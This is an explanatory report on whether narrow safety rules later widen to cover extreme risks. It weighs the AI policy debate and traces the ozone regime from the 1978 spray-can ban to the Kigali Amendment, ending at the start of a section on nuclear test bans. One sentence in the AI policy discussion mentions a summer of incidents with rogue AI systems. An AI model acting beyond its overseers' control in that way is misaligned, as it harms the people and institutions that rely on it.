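# Do narrow technology safety rules later expand to cover more extreme risks?

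## The stepping-stone argument and how history can test it

Governments usually begin to regulate a technology with a narrow rule about a harm that people can already see. A narrow rule targets a specific, present harm, product, substance or place, for example by banning one product or capping one pollutant, and leaves the rest of the technology alone. Some of the same technologies also carry an extreme risk, meaning a possible harm of national or global scale that is much worse than the one the first rule addressed. Over the following decades, the narrow rule may grow into a larger regime, meaning the laws, treaties, agencies and routines that together govern one technology or hazard. Only some regimes eventually cover the extreme risk.

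The stepping-stone strategy is to support narrow rules now in the expectation that they will make rules on extreme risks easier to pass later. Suppose a legislator asks a small organisation to endorse a bill on biased hiring software. The organisation's staff believe that future artificial intelligence (AI) could kill millions of people, and the bill would do almost nothing to prevent that. They might endorse it anyway because they expect rules on hiring software to make it easier to pass rules on more dangerous systems. Or they might fear that the bill will use up the legislature's interest in AI for a decade. Both are predictions about how politics works over many years, so the history of past safety rules is a natural place to check them.

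### How a narrow rule could help

The hopeful case is that enforcing a narrow rule prepares a government to regulate other dangers. To enforce the rule, an agency hires inspectors, chemists or engineers, who learn how the technology works and collect data that nobody outside the industry had before. They need legal powers, such as the power to demand records or enter a plant, which legislators can later apply to a different danger. All of this takes years. One starting assumption of *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's essay on AI governance, is that this lead time is long, so a government that waits for certainty before it builds expertise may have too little time left to use it. They want governments to prepare to regulate, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and definitions that officials can update quickly, while placing very light burdens on companies for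 now.

A first law also sets a precedent. Before it passes, opponents can argue that government has no business in the field at all. Afterwards the dispute is about how much. Herbert Lin (2024) made this point in the *Los Angeles Times* on behalf of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. Lin conceded that the bill was imperfect and called it "the beginning rather than the end of the AI regulatory game". (The governor vetoed it, so that particular beginning never came.)

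The fullest theory in support of the stepping-stone argument comes from climate policy, where scholars call the idea policy sequencing. Climate policy has lopsided politics at the start because companies that burn fossil fuels know what they stand to lose, while the companies that would gain barely exist. *Step-by-Step* (2024), part of a series on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that the first measures should therefore mostly aim to build new interest groups and convert old ones. For example, a subsidy for solar panels creates solar companies, which then lobby for the next law. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) describes California and the European Union as having followed such an order, supporting clean technology before putting a price on carbon.

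Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) turn the idea into a simple model in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*. Several barriers limit how strict a policy can be: its cost, opposition from established industries, weak institutions, and other jurisdictions that free-ride on the effort. The tightest barrier sets the limit. A first policy may loosen that barrier, and a second can then be stricter, up to the limit set by the next one. A measure that looks weak on its own can therefore be a sensible first step, provided it loosens the tightest barrier. The sequence can also stop at a barrier that the earlier policy did not address. For example, a policy that makes clean technology cheap does not create a competent regulator, so weak institutions may still prevent stricter rules.

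Finally, a rule can reveal warning signs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives this as the reason the company backed transparency laws in 2025. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the worst AI risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law written then might have missed them. Disclosure of safety procedures, test results and serious incidents would provide evidence for better-targeted laws later. Amodei now thinks the time for those laws has come, and wants government to have the power to block dangerous models. This is an unusually explicit statement of the strategy, but it comes from the head of a company that the laws regulate.

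### How it could do damage

A first law can also lead people to think the matter is settled. A legislator who has just voted for an AI bill can tell constituents that the job is done, and the next bill then has to compete with other legislation for time. This is an example of crowding out, in which a narrow rule reduces the attention, pressure or resources available for addressing a larger danger.

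Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sees that danger in a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. Political interest in AI was unusually high, and Hashim thinks a weak law could waste it. The draft would also have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI without letting the federal department in charge set its own safety standards, so stricter rules would have needed another act of Congress. After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the language on state laws. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a related complaint about a Californian transparency law, calling it a good first step for California but woefully inadequate for the whole country. Whether a law acts as a floor or a ceiling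 depends partly on who can still set stricter rules.

Early definitions, lists and routines can also persist after the danger has changed, a problem known as lock-in. Officials write a list or a threshold to fit the danger they know, and companies build their procedures around it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, applies the term "governance lock-in" to rules that cover only AI's direct effects on the environment. Such rules leave out, for example, what happens when AI helps a polluting industry run more efficiently and therefore for longer. Pahle and colleagues, who favour sequencing, also warn that a knowingly flawed first policy may put a government on a path that prevents stricter policy. They cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's view that governments only rarely manage to switch paths.

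A manufacturer with an approved product and a compliance department has reason to defend the old rule, because it gains little from a new law that reopens settled requirements. The supporters a first rule creates may therefore defend that rule as it stands without helping to pass the next one.

Political effort is also finite, and a campaign can leave its side weaker. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, looks back on two years of attempts to regulate AI systems that mostly did not exist yet. These attempts created paperwork and ill will immediately, while their benefits lay in the future. Some campaigners relied on the prospect of AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when the evidence at the time suggested a smaller danger. After the fight over SB 1047, opponents of regulation knew each other and knew which attacks worked. Leicht would have put the effort into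 government institutes that study and test AI, which provoke far less resistance and can speak with authority when the next opening comes. His objection is to attempting too much too soon, so it partly favours starting small. The damage also did not block AI policy for long. Less than two years later, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems, Hashim described the opening for AI policy as wide.

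A weak rule could also make things worse directly, before it has any effect on later politics. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model with a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts the developer's system to a particular use. The two companies bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. If the regulator places a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable standards on both companies improve both safety and performance, because the regulation commits each company to its share of the work. The result is theoretical, and it concerns which companies a rule covers, not whether the rule later expands. It is still relevant here because people who accept the stepping-stone argument would be inclined to support light rules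 on particular uses of AI.

### The dispute among people who want AI regulation

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reject the idea that campaigners must choose between present and future harms. Their argument has a practical part and a political one. The practical part is that discrimination, invasions of privacy and catastrophic risks all call for oversight at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to adjustments after release. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A red team hired to look for toxic output also learns how easily people can manipulate the system, how it acts in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains. Once a law requires such tests, legislators facing a new threat can amend that law instead of starting from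 nothing.

Politically, work on each kind of risk can help the other. Rules on present harms get AI onto the agenda, which Tokson and colleagues regard as the difficult step, and fear of catastrophe brings in people who would never have campaigned about privacy. Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that addressing one kind of AI risk will hinder work on another.

The practical part of the argument is convincing for red teaming, because one procedure can catch both sorts of problem. It is much less convincing for the hiring bill, because an audit of who got job interviews doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. For rules like the hiring bill, the argument depends almost entirely on the political part, which is a claim about what legislators and the public do next.

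In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025), a law professor sceptical of AI regulation in general, criticises writers who agreed that AI could cause mass casualties but opposed New York's RAISE Act, a bill about exactly that risk, because they preferred a better federal law. Salib replies that nobody was offering such a law, and that the realistic alternative was no law at all. The form of the argument seems right, but its conclusion depends on what other bills are on offer, which can change quickly. By October 2026, part of Hashim's case against the Anthropic draft was that a stronger federal bill already existed.

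*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026) is the most direct attempt to weigh all this. Michael Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe, so no modest rule comes near the goal. Dickens still sees several uses for such rules. A ban would require monitoring who can build advanced AI, and governments can start working on that now. Published safety tests and whistleblower protections would make a frightening incident more likely to come to light before it is too late. A first law might also shift the Overton window, the range of policies politicians regard as acceptable.

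Dickens is openly unsure about that last point. A brief literature review found that strong regulation followed weak regulation in some cases but not in others. The most rigorous relevant research Dickens could find was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, the supposed tendency of people who grant a small request to grant a larger one later. Its results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Dickens also takes seriously the possibility that people who already have some rules will ask why they need more.

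How to divide effort between weak and strong rules remains a judgement call. Working on weak rules takes time away from strong ones, but publicly endorsing a weak bill has almost no downside when no stronger bill is competing. Dickens concludes that weak AI regulations are good and strong ones are a lot better, and would put additional effort into the strong ones. Dickens also describes the arguments for this position as far from definitive.

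Dickens writes about weak rules, which are different from narrow ones. A law that makes AI companies publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe is weak, but it concerns the extreme risk from the start and needs only to become stricter. A ban on one type of faked image is narrow even if it carries a prison sentence, and it would have to change its subject to cover extreme risks. People arguing about AI often switch between hoping that weak rules will become stricter and hoping that narrow rules will broaden without noticing the difference, and the historical evidence bears differently on each.

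### Strengthening, widening and the other outcomes

Suppose factories in some country use a solvent whose fumes give workers headaches, and parliament limits the fumes. Chemists also know that a large spill would poison the river that supplies half the country with drinking water, but the law does not cover spills. Ten years later, parliament halves the permitted level of fumes and doubles the number of inspectors. This is strengthening, which means making a rule stricter, faster or better enforced against the same kind of harm. If parliament instead sent the inspectors to check the storage tanks, under new rules designed to protect the river, it would be widening the regime, or extending it to a different or more severe kind of harm.

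Pahle and colleagues make a similar distinction between "ratcheting up", where policy becomes more stringent, and "ratcheting out", where it becomes broader. Ratcheting out is a looser notion than widening because it includes expansion into new industries and jurisdictions. If parliament extended the fume limit to a second solvent that also causes headaches, that would count as ratcheting out even though it would not make the river any safer.

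Only widening fully tests the stepping-stone strategy. If someone backed the fume limit to protect the river, and the country ends up with clean factory air but unguarded tanks, the strategy has failed. Strengthening is still worth recording because it shows that a regime can learn and gain resources, and it is close to what people hope for from a weak rule that already addresses the right danger. Widening can also be weak. A duty merely to write and file a spill plan would technically qualify, so it matters how much the wider rule demands.

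After a first rule, a regime may widen, or it may only strengthen, getting better at its original job. It may stall, with the rule more or less unchanged while the technology advances. Or it may retreat, because legislators repeal the rule, judges narrow it or officials stop enforcing it. These outcomes describe periods more than whole histories. A regime can stall for thirty years and then widen in two, and an observer who stopped watching in year twenty-nine would have concluded that it had failed to widen.

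### Why one thing following another proves little

If the river law does arrive, the fume limit may have led to it, or growing public dislike of chemical companies may have produced both. Dickens raises this problem about weak and strong regulation in general, and Anthropic's change of position illustrates it. The company supported transparency laws first and binding rules later. By November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wanted legislation to include evaluators embedded in AI companies and limits on how fast AI improves itself. But the main reason Amodei gave for moving beyond transparency was evidence of what new models could do, above all the cybersecurity risks of one called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have built that model and discovered those risks without any transparency law.

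Causation can also run both ways. Strict climate policy may cut emissions, or earlier cuts in emissions may make strict policy affordable. In *Which drives what?*, Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas propose to separate these with Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past values of one series help to predict another. They would apply it to about twenty years of targets, carbon prices and emissions across many countries. Nobody has a similar yearly index of how strictly the world governs dangerous pathogens. Even for climate policy, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) note in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* that the idea of sequencing had become influential without much evidence beyond selected cases. In the G20 economies, they find a consistent sequence of policies leading towards carbon pricing. This is better evidence than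 selected cases, but it does not establish that the early policies caused the later ones.

The choice of cases introduces another bias. Scholars tend to study regimes that exist, especially successful ones such as the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complain that research on international regimes therefore "has no control groups". Many scholars, they note, credit expert networks with bringing environmental treaties about. Similar networks have been just as active on coral reefs, but governments never opened formal negotiations on a reef treaty. A researcher who looked only at successes would conclude that the experts caused them. A narrow first rule could mislead researchers in the same way, because almost every mature regime began with one, but so did many regimes that never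 developed further.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the first rule. A bad spill might have produced a river law anyway, and perhaps sooner, because no minister could have pointed to the existing Solvents Act and promised a review.

Pahle and colleagues say that anyone who claims one policy led to another must show that a barrier existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped remove it, and show that stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do rigorously. A more modest approach is to look for traces of the earlier policy in the later one. If the river law relies on the fume inspectors, their legal right of entry and their records of how much solvent each factory holds, then the fume limit made a definite contribution. If a new ministry wrote the river law from scratch after a spill, the fume limit probably contributed little. It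 may even have delayed the river law, and letters or parliamentary debates from the time will sometimes show whether it did.

### Five questions for a past regime

Ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear tests, nuclear materials, industrial chemicals, genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens have all been regulated for decades. These six cases include stalls as well as successes, which reduces the bias towards well-known successes, but they are far too few to estimate a success rate from. The same five questions apply to each case.

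- What did the first rule cover? The precise wording matters, because a rule about a substance, a place or a source of funding leaves different gaps.
- Did people already know about the larger danger? If they did not, a later extension may simply be a response to a discovery. If they knew and left it out to get a deal, they were making much the same bet as a campaigner who backs a modest AI bill today.
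- What set off the change? Often it was a triggering event, a discovery, accident or attack that abruptly changes what is politically possible. The first rule may still have affected how quickly and how well governments responded.
- What did the later rule reuse? Staff, data, legal powers and meeting places are the likeliest candidates, and they are the best available evidence that the first rule did some of the work.
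- What stayed outside? A regime can expand for half a century and still leave out the activity that worried people most at the beginning.

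## Ozone: from spray cans to gases that warm the climate

A layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. For decades companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, to cool refrigerators, propel hairspray, clean electronics and blow insulating foam, because they were cheap and not poisonous. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. By 2016 an international treaty covered almost every ozone-destroying chemical, as well as a family of gases that hardly affect ozone but warm the climate. This may be the best historical example of a regime that expanded, though its first ten years seem more like a warning against the stepping-stone strategy.

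### The spray-can ban

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published a theory of how CFCs destroy ozone. The chemicals are stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland told reporters that losing a tenth of the ozone layer could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. They called for spray cans containing CFCs to be boycotted and banned.

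So the larger danger was publicly known before any rule existed. A leaking refrigerator releases the same gases as a can of deodorant, but the deodorant was much easier to change. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes what followed. The industry bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. Then SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, broke with the rest of the industry and gave up CFCs. Its competitors followed, and several of them advertised against products that still used the chemicals. Oregon passed its own ban.

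Federal agencies banned non-essential CFC propellants in 1978, partly under the new Toxic Substances Control Act. By then almost every American company had already switched, in part because the alternatives were cheaper. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also passed bans, but most of Europe did not.

### Why the second step failed

The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs and eventually ban them altogether, but the proposal failed.

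DuPont, which owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs, helped to organise a trade association to fight wider regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy, concludes that the lobbying was hardly necessary because public interest and press attention had waned once CFCs were gone from spray cans. If the spray-can ban caused this decline, it is a clear case of crowding out. Protest against nuclear weapons faded in a similar way after the 1963 test ban. However, the study gives no polls or counts of news stories to support the claim, and two other things changed at about the same time. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little sympathy for wider regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy published new estimates that put the likely ozone loss at only 2 to 4%.

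Neither Reagan's presidency nor the lower estimates can explain why the public had already lost interest by 1980, when he was not yet president and the official forecast was still alarming. The ban, or perhaps the boycott before it, is a more plausible reason, though attention to any scare tends to fade by itself. The EPA still made its proposal without much public pressure. Most likely, the loss of interest left the proposal with few defenders, and the election and the lower estimates then ended it.

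Most of Europe provides a rough comparison, because its governments had not banned CFC sprays. If the American ban had ended the pressure for wider controls in the United States, that pressure might have lasted longer in Europe. Instead, European governments rejected even the American approach, and their companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. This is only weak evidence against the crowding-out explanation, because Europeans may never have been as worried as Americans.

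The ban had also covered a use in which CFCs were easy to replace. By the late 1970s, DuPont's chemists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs in other uses, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In Pahle and colleagues' model of policy sequencing, this lack of affordable substitutes was the biggest barrier to further regulation, and a rule about spray cans did nothing to reduce it. DuPont stopped funding research on alternatives in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale.

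Maxwell and Briscoe report that by the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall caused by the aerosol ban. The industry expected CFC use to keep growing by several per cent a year indefinitely. Seven years after the ban, no further step to protect the ozone layer was in sight.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of sides

Diplomats had been working on the problem separately. In March 1985, after four years of talks under the United Nations Environment Programme, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and exchange data, but it didn't require any cuts and mentioned CFCs only in an annex. The convention still proved useful later, because it gave governments a framework to which they could attach binding protocols and because it referred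 to changes in the climate as well as in the ozone layer.

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. Existing models had predicted a gradual thinning over many decades, so the speed and size of the loss were a shock. People soon called it the ozone hole, a name that got far more attention than talk of a declining trend. The discovery was a triggering event in the full sense, even though the measurements showing that CFCs were responsible came only after governments had signed a treaty.

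DuPont changed its position in 1986. That June two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review of the evidence using production figures from a reporting system the industry had set up. They concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted first. In September DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFC production.

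Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company also had good commercial reasons. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with poor profits. The substitutes would be speciality chemicals that only a handful of large companies could make, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. A refrigerator contains so little refrigerant that its maker could absorb the increase. But customers had no reason to switch, and only governments could give them one. Under a worldwide limit on production, every buyer would know that CFCs might run short.

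DuPont's managers always insisted that they had followed the science. That explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one because by 1986 the science and the company's commercial interests favored the same course, but DuPont's earlier conduct fits the commercial explanation rather well. It had dropped its research on substitutes when there was no market for them and resumed it when regulation might create one. DuPont did not get everything it hoped for. For example, it lost some of its most profitable business when electronics companies replaced their CFC solvents with water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning circuit boards at all.

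The spray-can ban contributed to this reversal in a way its supporters had not planned. The boycott and ban removed so much American demand that US producers were left with idle factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European companies kept their aerosol customers, while DuPont and its American rivals lost an estimated 20% of the world market. CFCs were easier to give up because they earned these companies little, and companies that had suffered under a national rule had a strong interest in an international one. DuPont's support for a treaty depended partly on assurances that it would give European producers no advantage. Although the ban had probably reduced public pressure around 1980, by 1986 it had also weakened one of the main opponents of the next rule.

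In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used to put out fires. Developed countries had to halve their production and use of the CFCs by the end of the century, while developing countries got a grace period during which their use could grow. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, which gave those countries a reason to join.

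### How the treaty grew

The Protocol's original limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but its procedures for making them stricter set it apart. Most importantly, these procedures distinguish adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical already on the list. It takes effect automatically, so opponents can't block it by persuading a national parliament to refuse ratification. An amendment adds new chemicals or new kinds of obligation, and binds only the countries that ratify it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) briefly recounts the main steps, and Andersen and colleagues give the reasons for the later ones.

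| Year | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Limits on five CFCs and three halons |
| 1990 | London Amendment | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
| 1992 | Copenhagen Amendment | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide |
| 1997 | Montreal Amendment | Licences for imports and exports |
| 1999 | Beijing Amendment | Bromochloromethane and limits on HCFC production |
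| 2007 | Adjustment | A faster end to HCFCs, mainly for the sake of the climate |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), for the climate alone |

Parties usually tightened the existing timetables at the same meetings. In London, for example, they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The list of ozone-depleting substances eventually reached about 100. None of this was widening, because each new chemical was added for destroying ozone, the harm the treaty already addressed. The 2007 adjustment was a transitional case. HCFCs destroy ozone and were already on the list, but the main argument for phasing them out sooner was that they also warm the planet.

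Expert panels supplied much of the evidence for these decisions. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, organised them in 1988 to cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Governments ask the panels questions and cannot censor the answers. Tolba put industry engineers on the technology panel, especially from companies that had promised to stop using CFCs. When a delegation claimed that no substitute existed for a particular use, the panel often included someone whose employer was already using one. The scientists' remit has expanded with the treaty. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the latest assessment also covers HFCs and the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed way to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

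Another barrier was that developing countries saw no reason to pay for a problem they had barely contributed to. In 1990 industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of all CFCs. But developing countries' use was rising fast, so the treaty could not work without them. The parties removed this barrier by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to a safer chemical. Richer countries refill it every three years. The treaty also has penalties, which the parties use sparingly. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had done this to any country for a group of controlled chemicals.

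### Kigali: the clearest widening

HFCs contain no chlorine, so they were an obvious replacement for CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. But some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. This was known by 1997, when Maxwell and Briscoe wrote about the "environmental cloud" over DuPont's new refrigerants. By 2016, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the office that administers the treaty. The main cause was the Protocol itself, because companies needed replacements for the chemicals it was phasing out. Growing demand for air conditioning also contributed.

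The parties negotiated a response for seven years and finished after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda. For the first time, they added chemicals to the list that do not themselves destroy ozone, though these may affect it very slightly by changing temperatures in the stratosphere. The legal justification came from the Vienna Convention, which obliges governments to protect health and the environment from harmful effects and also refers to changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The official text, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), cites the convention's ordinary procedure for amending protocols. A few general phrases in the 1985 convention, which itself required no cuts, allowed the parties to regulate a different danger 31 years later.

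The amendment reduces HFCs without eliminating them. Most developed countries had to cut production and consumption 10% below a baseline by 2019 and 40% by 2024, and must cut them 85% by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and must start cutting in 2029 and reach an 80% cut by 2045. Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia, where some alternatives work less well, have until 2028 to freeze theirs and until 2047 to cut them 85%. The Ozone Secretariat cites projections that the full schedule will prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

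Results so far are good. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from mid-November, puts ratifications at 176 of the 198 parties, with Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria and Ukraine among the 22 that have not ratified. Almost all the parties with a target have met it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and in developing countries the fall began a year before their freeze. That early fall is encouraging, but it may partly reflect stockpiling. Most developing countries' baselines depend on how much they used between 2020 and 2022, so some importers may have stocked up during those years and bought less afterwards.

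The parties returned to Kigali in November 2026 for their annual meeting, with more modest results. They agreed to provide the Multilateral Fund with $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. During the talks, allAfrica reported that the treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Donors had complained for months that the panel's estimates assumed the highest use the treaty allows instead of actual use, and that the last budget had been too large. The unspent money gives their complaints some support, so the gap between the agreed funding and the estimated need may be less serious than it looks.

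The meeting also exposed weaknesses in monitoring. Measurements of the atmosphere show more HFC-23 than governments' reports can account for. HFC-23 is an especially powerful greenhouse gas and mostly an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties responded by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, or on measures to improve licensing and fight illegal trade.

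Even so, Kigali is a convincing case of one rule helping to produce another, because the later rule reused so much of the earlier one. Governments report their HFC data through the existing system, negotiate at the existing meetings and take advice from the same panels. The Multilateral Fund, which was already 26 years old when governments adopted the amendment, has approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries. Governments could have tried to control HFCs through the UN climate treaties, which address emissions in general, but the Ozone Secretariat argues that the Protocol's method of limiting production and consumption suited HFCs better, since substitutes already existed for many of their uses.

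HFCs would have been a much smaller problem without the phase-out of CFCs, so Kigali was partly correcting a problem the Protocol had created. But CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, as the scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan pointed out in 1975, and most uses did not move to HFCs. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting chemicals switched to fluorinated replacements. The rest changed to other technologies, contained the chemicals better or did without them.

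### Nitrous oxide and other gaps

The chemist Paul Crutzen warned in 1970 that nitrous oxide from fertiliser and burning fuel might deplete the ozone layer, four years before anyone published the same warning about CFCs. The treaty that grew out of the CFC warning still does not limit nitrous oxide, which DevelopmentAid reports is now the most significant ozone-depleting substance that people emit.

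Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency warn in *Climate, ozone and nitrous oxide* that, on current trends, ozone could fall to its lowest levels ever over large parts of the world. They say that no party formally raised nitrous oxide at a Montreal Protocol meeting until July 2026, when Lesotho asked only for an assessment by the expert panels. Several countries objected. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and others, argued that governments were already busy with the Kigali Amendment, that developing countries depend on farming and that other treaties would be a better place for the issue. Russia's delegation denied that nitrous oxide had any connection with atmospheric ozone. Lesotho withdrew the proposal, saying that African governments needed to discuss it further, and hoped to bring it back at a later meeting.

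The treaty is not well suited to controlling nitrous oxide. Its limits on production and trade work well for a chemical that a few companies make to sell. But most nitrous oxide from human activity comes from soil bacteria acting on fertiliser and manure, so there are no factories to close or shipments to inspect. No equivalent of DuPont has a profitable replacement ready, either. Farmers would bear much of the cost, and in many countries they have more political influence than aerosol manufacturers.

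The Environmental Investigation Agency suggests starting with chemical plants that release nitrous oxide as a by-product. It estimates that this could prevent emissions equivalent to 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. Switzerland's delegation made a similar point in July. The Kigali Amendment set a precedent by requiring countries to limit by-product emissions of HFC-23. The unexplained HFC-23 in the atmosphere suggests that a similar rule for nitrous oxide would be harder to check than a limit on sales.

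Another gap, and a clear example of lock-in, dates from the London Amendment of 1990, which changed the treaty's definition of "production" to leave out any chemical used up as an ingredient, or feedstock, in making another. Some feedstock leaks into the air, although the exemption seemed sensible because a chemical that turns into another one should never get there. The chemical industry has also grown. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), emissions from feedstocks, together with space debris, could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade. In 2025, the parties put off a decision on feedstocks.

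### Does ozone fit the strategy?

The answer depends on which rule counts as the first. The 1978 ban was narrow because it covered one type of product. But its supporters were already worried about the whole ozone layer, so even the spray-can campaign addressed a small part of the extreme risk. That differs from supporting a rule on biased hiring software in the hope of later controlling dangerous AI. The Montreal Protocol fits that model even less, because it addressed a global danger from the start but was too weak. It grew stronger, from a 50% cut in five CFCs to a near-total phase-out of about 100 chemicals. This is good evidence for starting with weak rules about the right danger, provided they include a way to tighten them, but much weaker evidence for starting with narrow rules on other harms.

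Kigali is a better test because the parties did extend the treaty to a different global danger, but conditions were unusually favourable. HFCs came from the same industry as CFCs and were used in the same kinds of machines, and chemical companies again had newer refrigerants to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe had doubted that the ozone treaty could be a model for climate policy, because cutting greenhouse gases in general would impose heavy costs on particular industries while spreading the benefits thinly. The parties avoided that problem at Kigali by choosing the few greenhouse gases whose economics resembled those of CFCs.

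The parties found it easier to add HFCs, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, than nitrous oxide, which does destroy it. Familiarity with the industry mattered more than the type of harm, because the parties' inspectors, import licences and funding were all designed for companies that make and sell refrigerants. HFCs came from that industry, and nitrous oxide came from one the parties were not used to regulating.

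## Nuclear tests: ending the fallout without ending the testing

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The treaty stopped these three countries from spreading large amounts of fallout, the radioactive dust and rain that had caused a health scare over weapons tests. But all three continued to test underground for almost thirty years. Governments did not finish a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

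The rule, like the American ban on CFC sprays, covered the part of the problem that ordinary people noticed most. But many of the campaigners behind it cared at least as much about nuclear war as about fallout, and hoped that a test ban would be the first step towards disarmament, which is close to the stepping-stone strategy. Much of their movement collapsed within a year of winning the ban.

### How fallout became an argument against the arms race

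At the end of February 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. The bomb's designers had expected an explosion equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarises a secret military analysis from that May, which found that such a bomb could make around 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 85 miles away. One crew member died, and radiation played a role in his death.

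Japanese officials tried to calm shoppers by checking tuna against the strictest radiation standards available. Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, a history of the test-ban controversy, reports that the checks instead turned up more contaminated fish, and that a national panic followed. Housewives led the anti-nuclear movement that grew out of the panic.

In America and Britain the worry was milk. One product of a nuclear explosion is strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows and from their milk into children's bones. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested the bombs, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about strontium in food. (In 2001 a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 American cancer deaths.)

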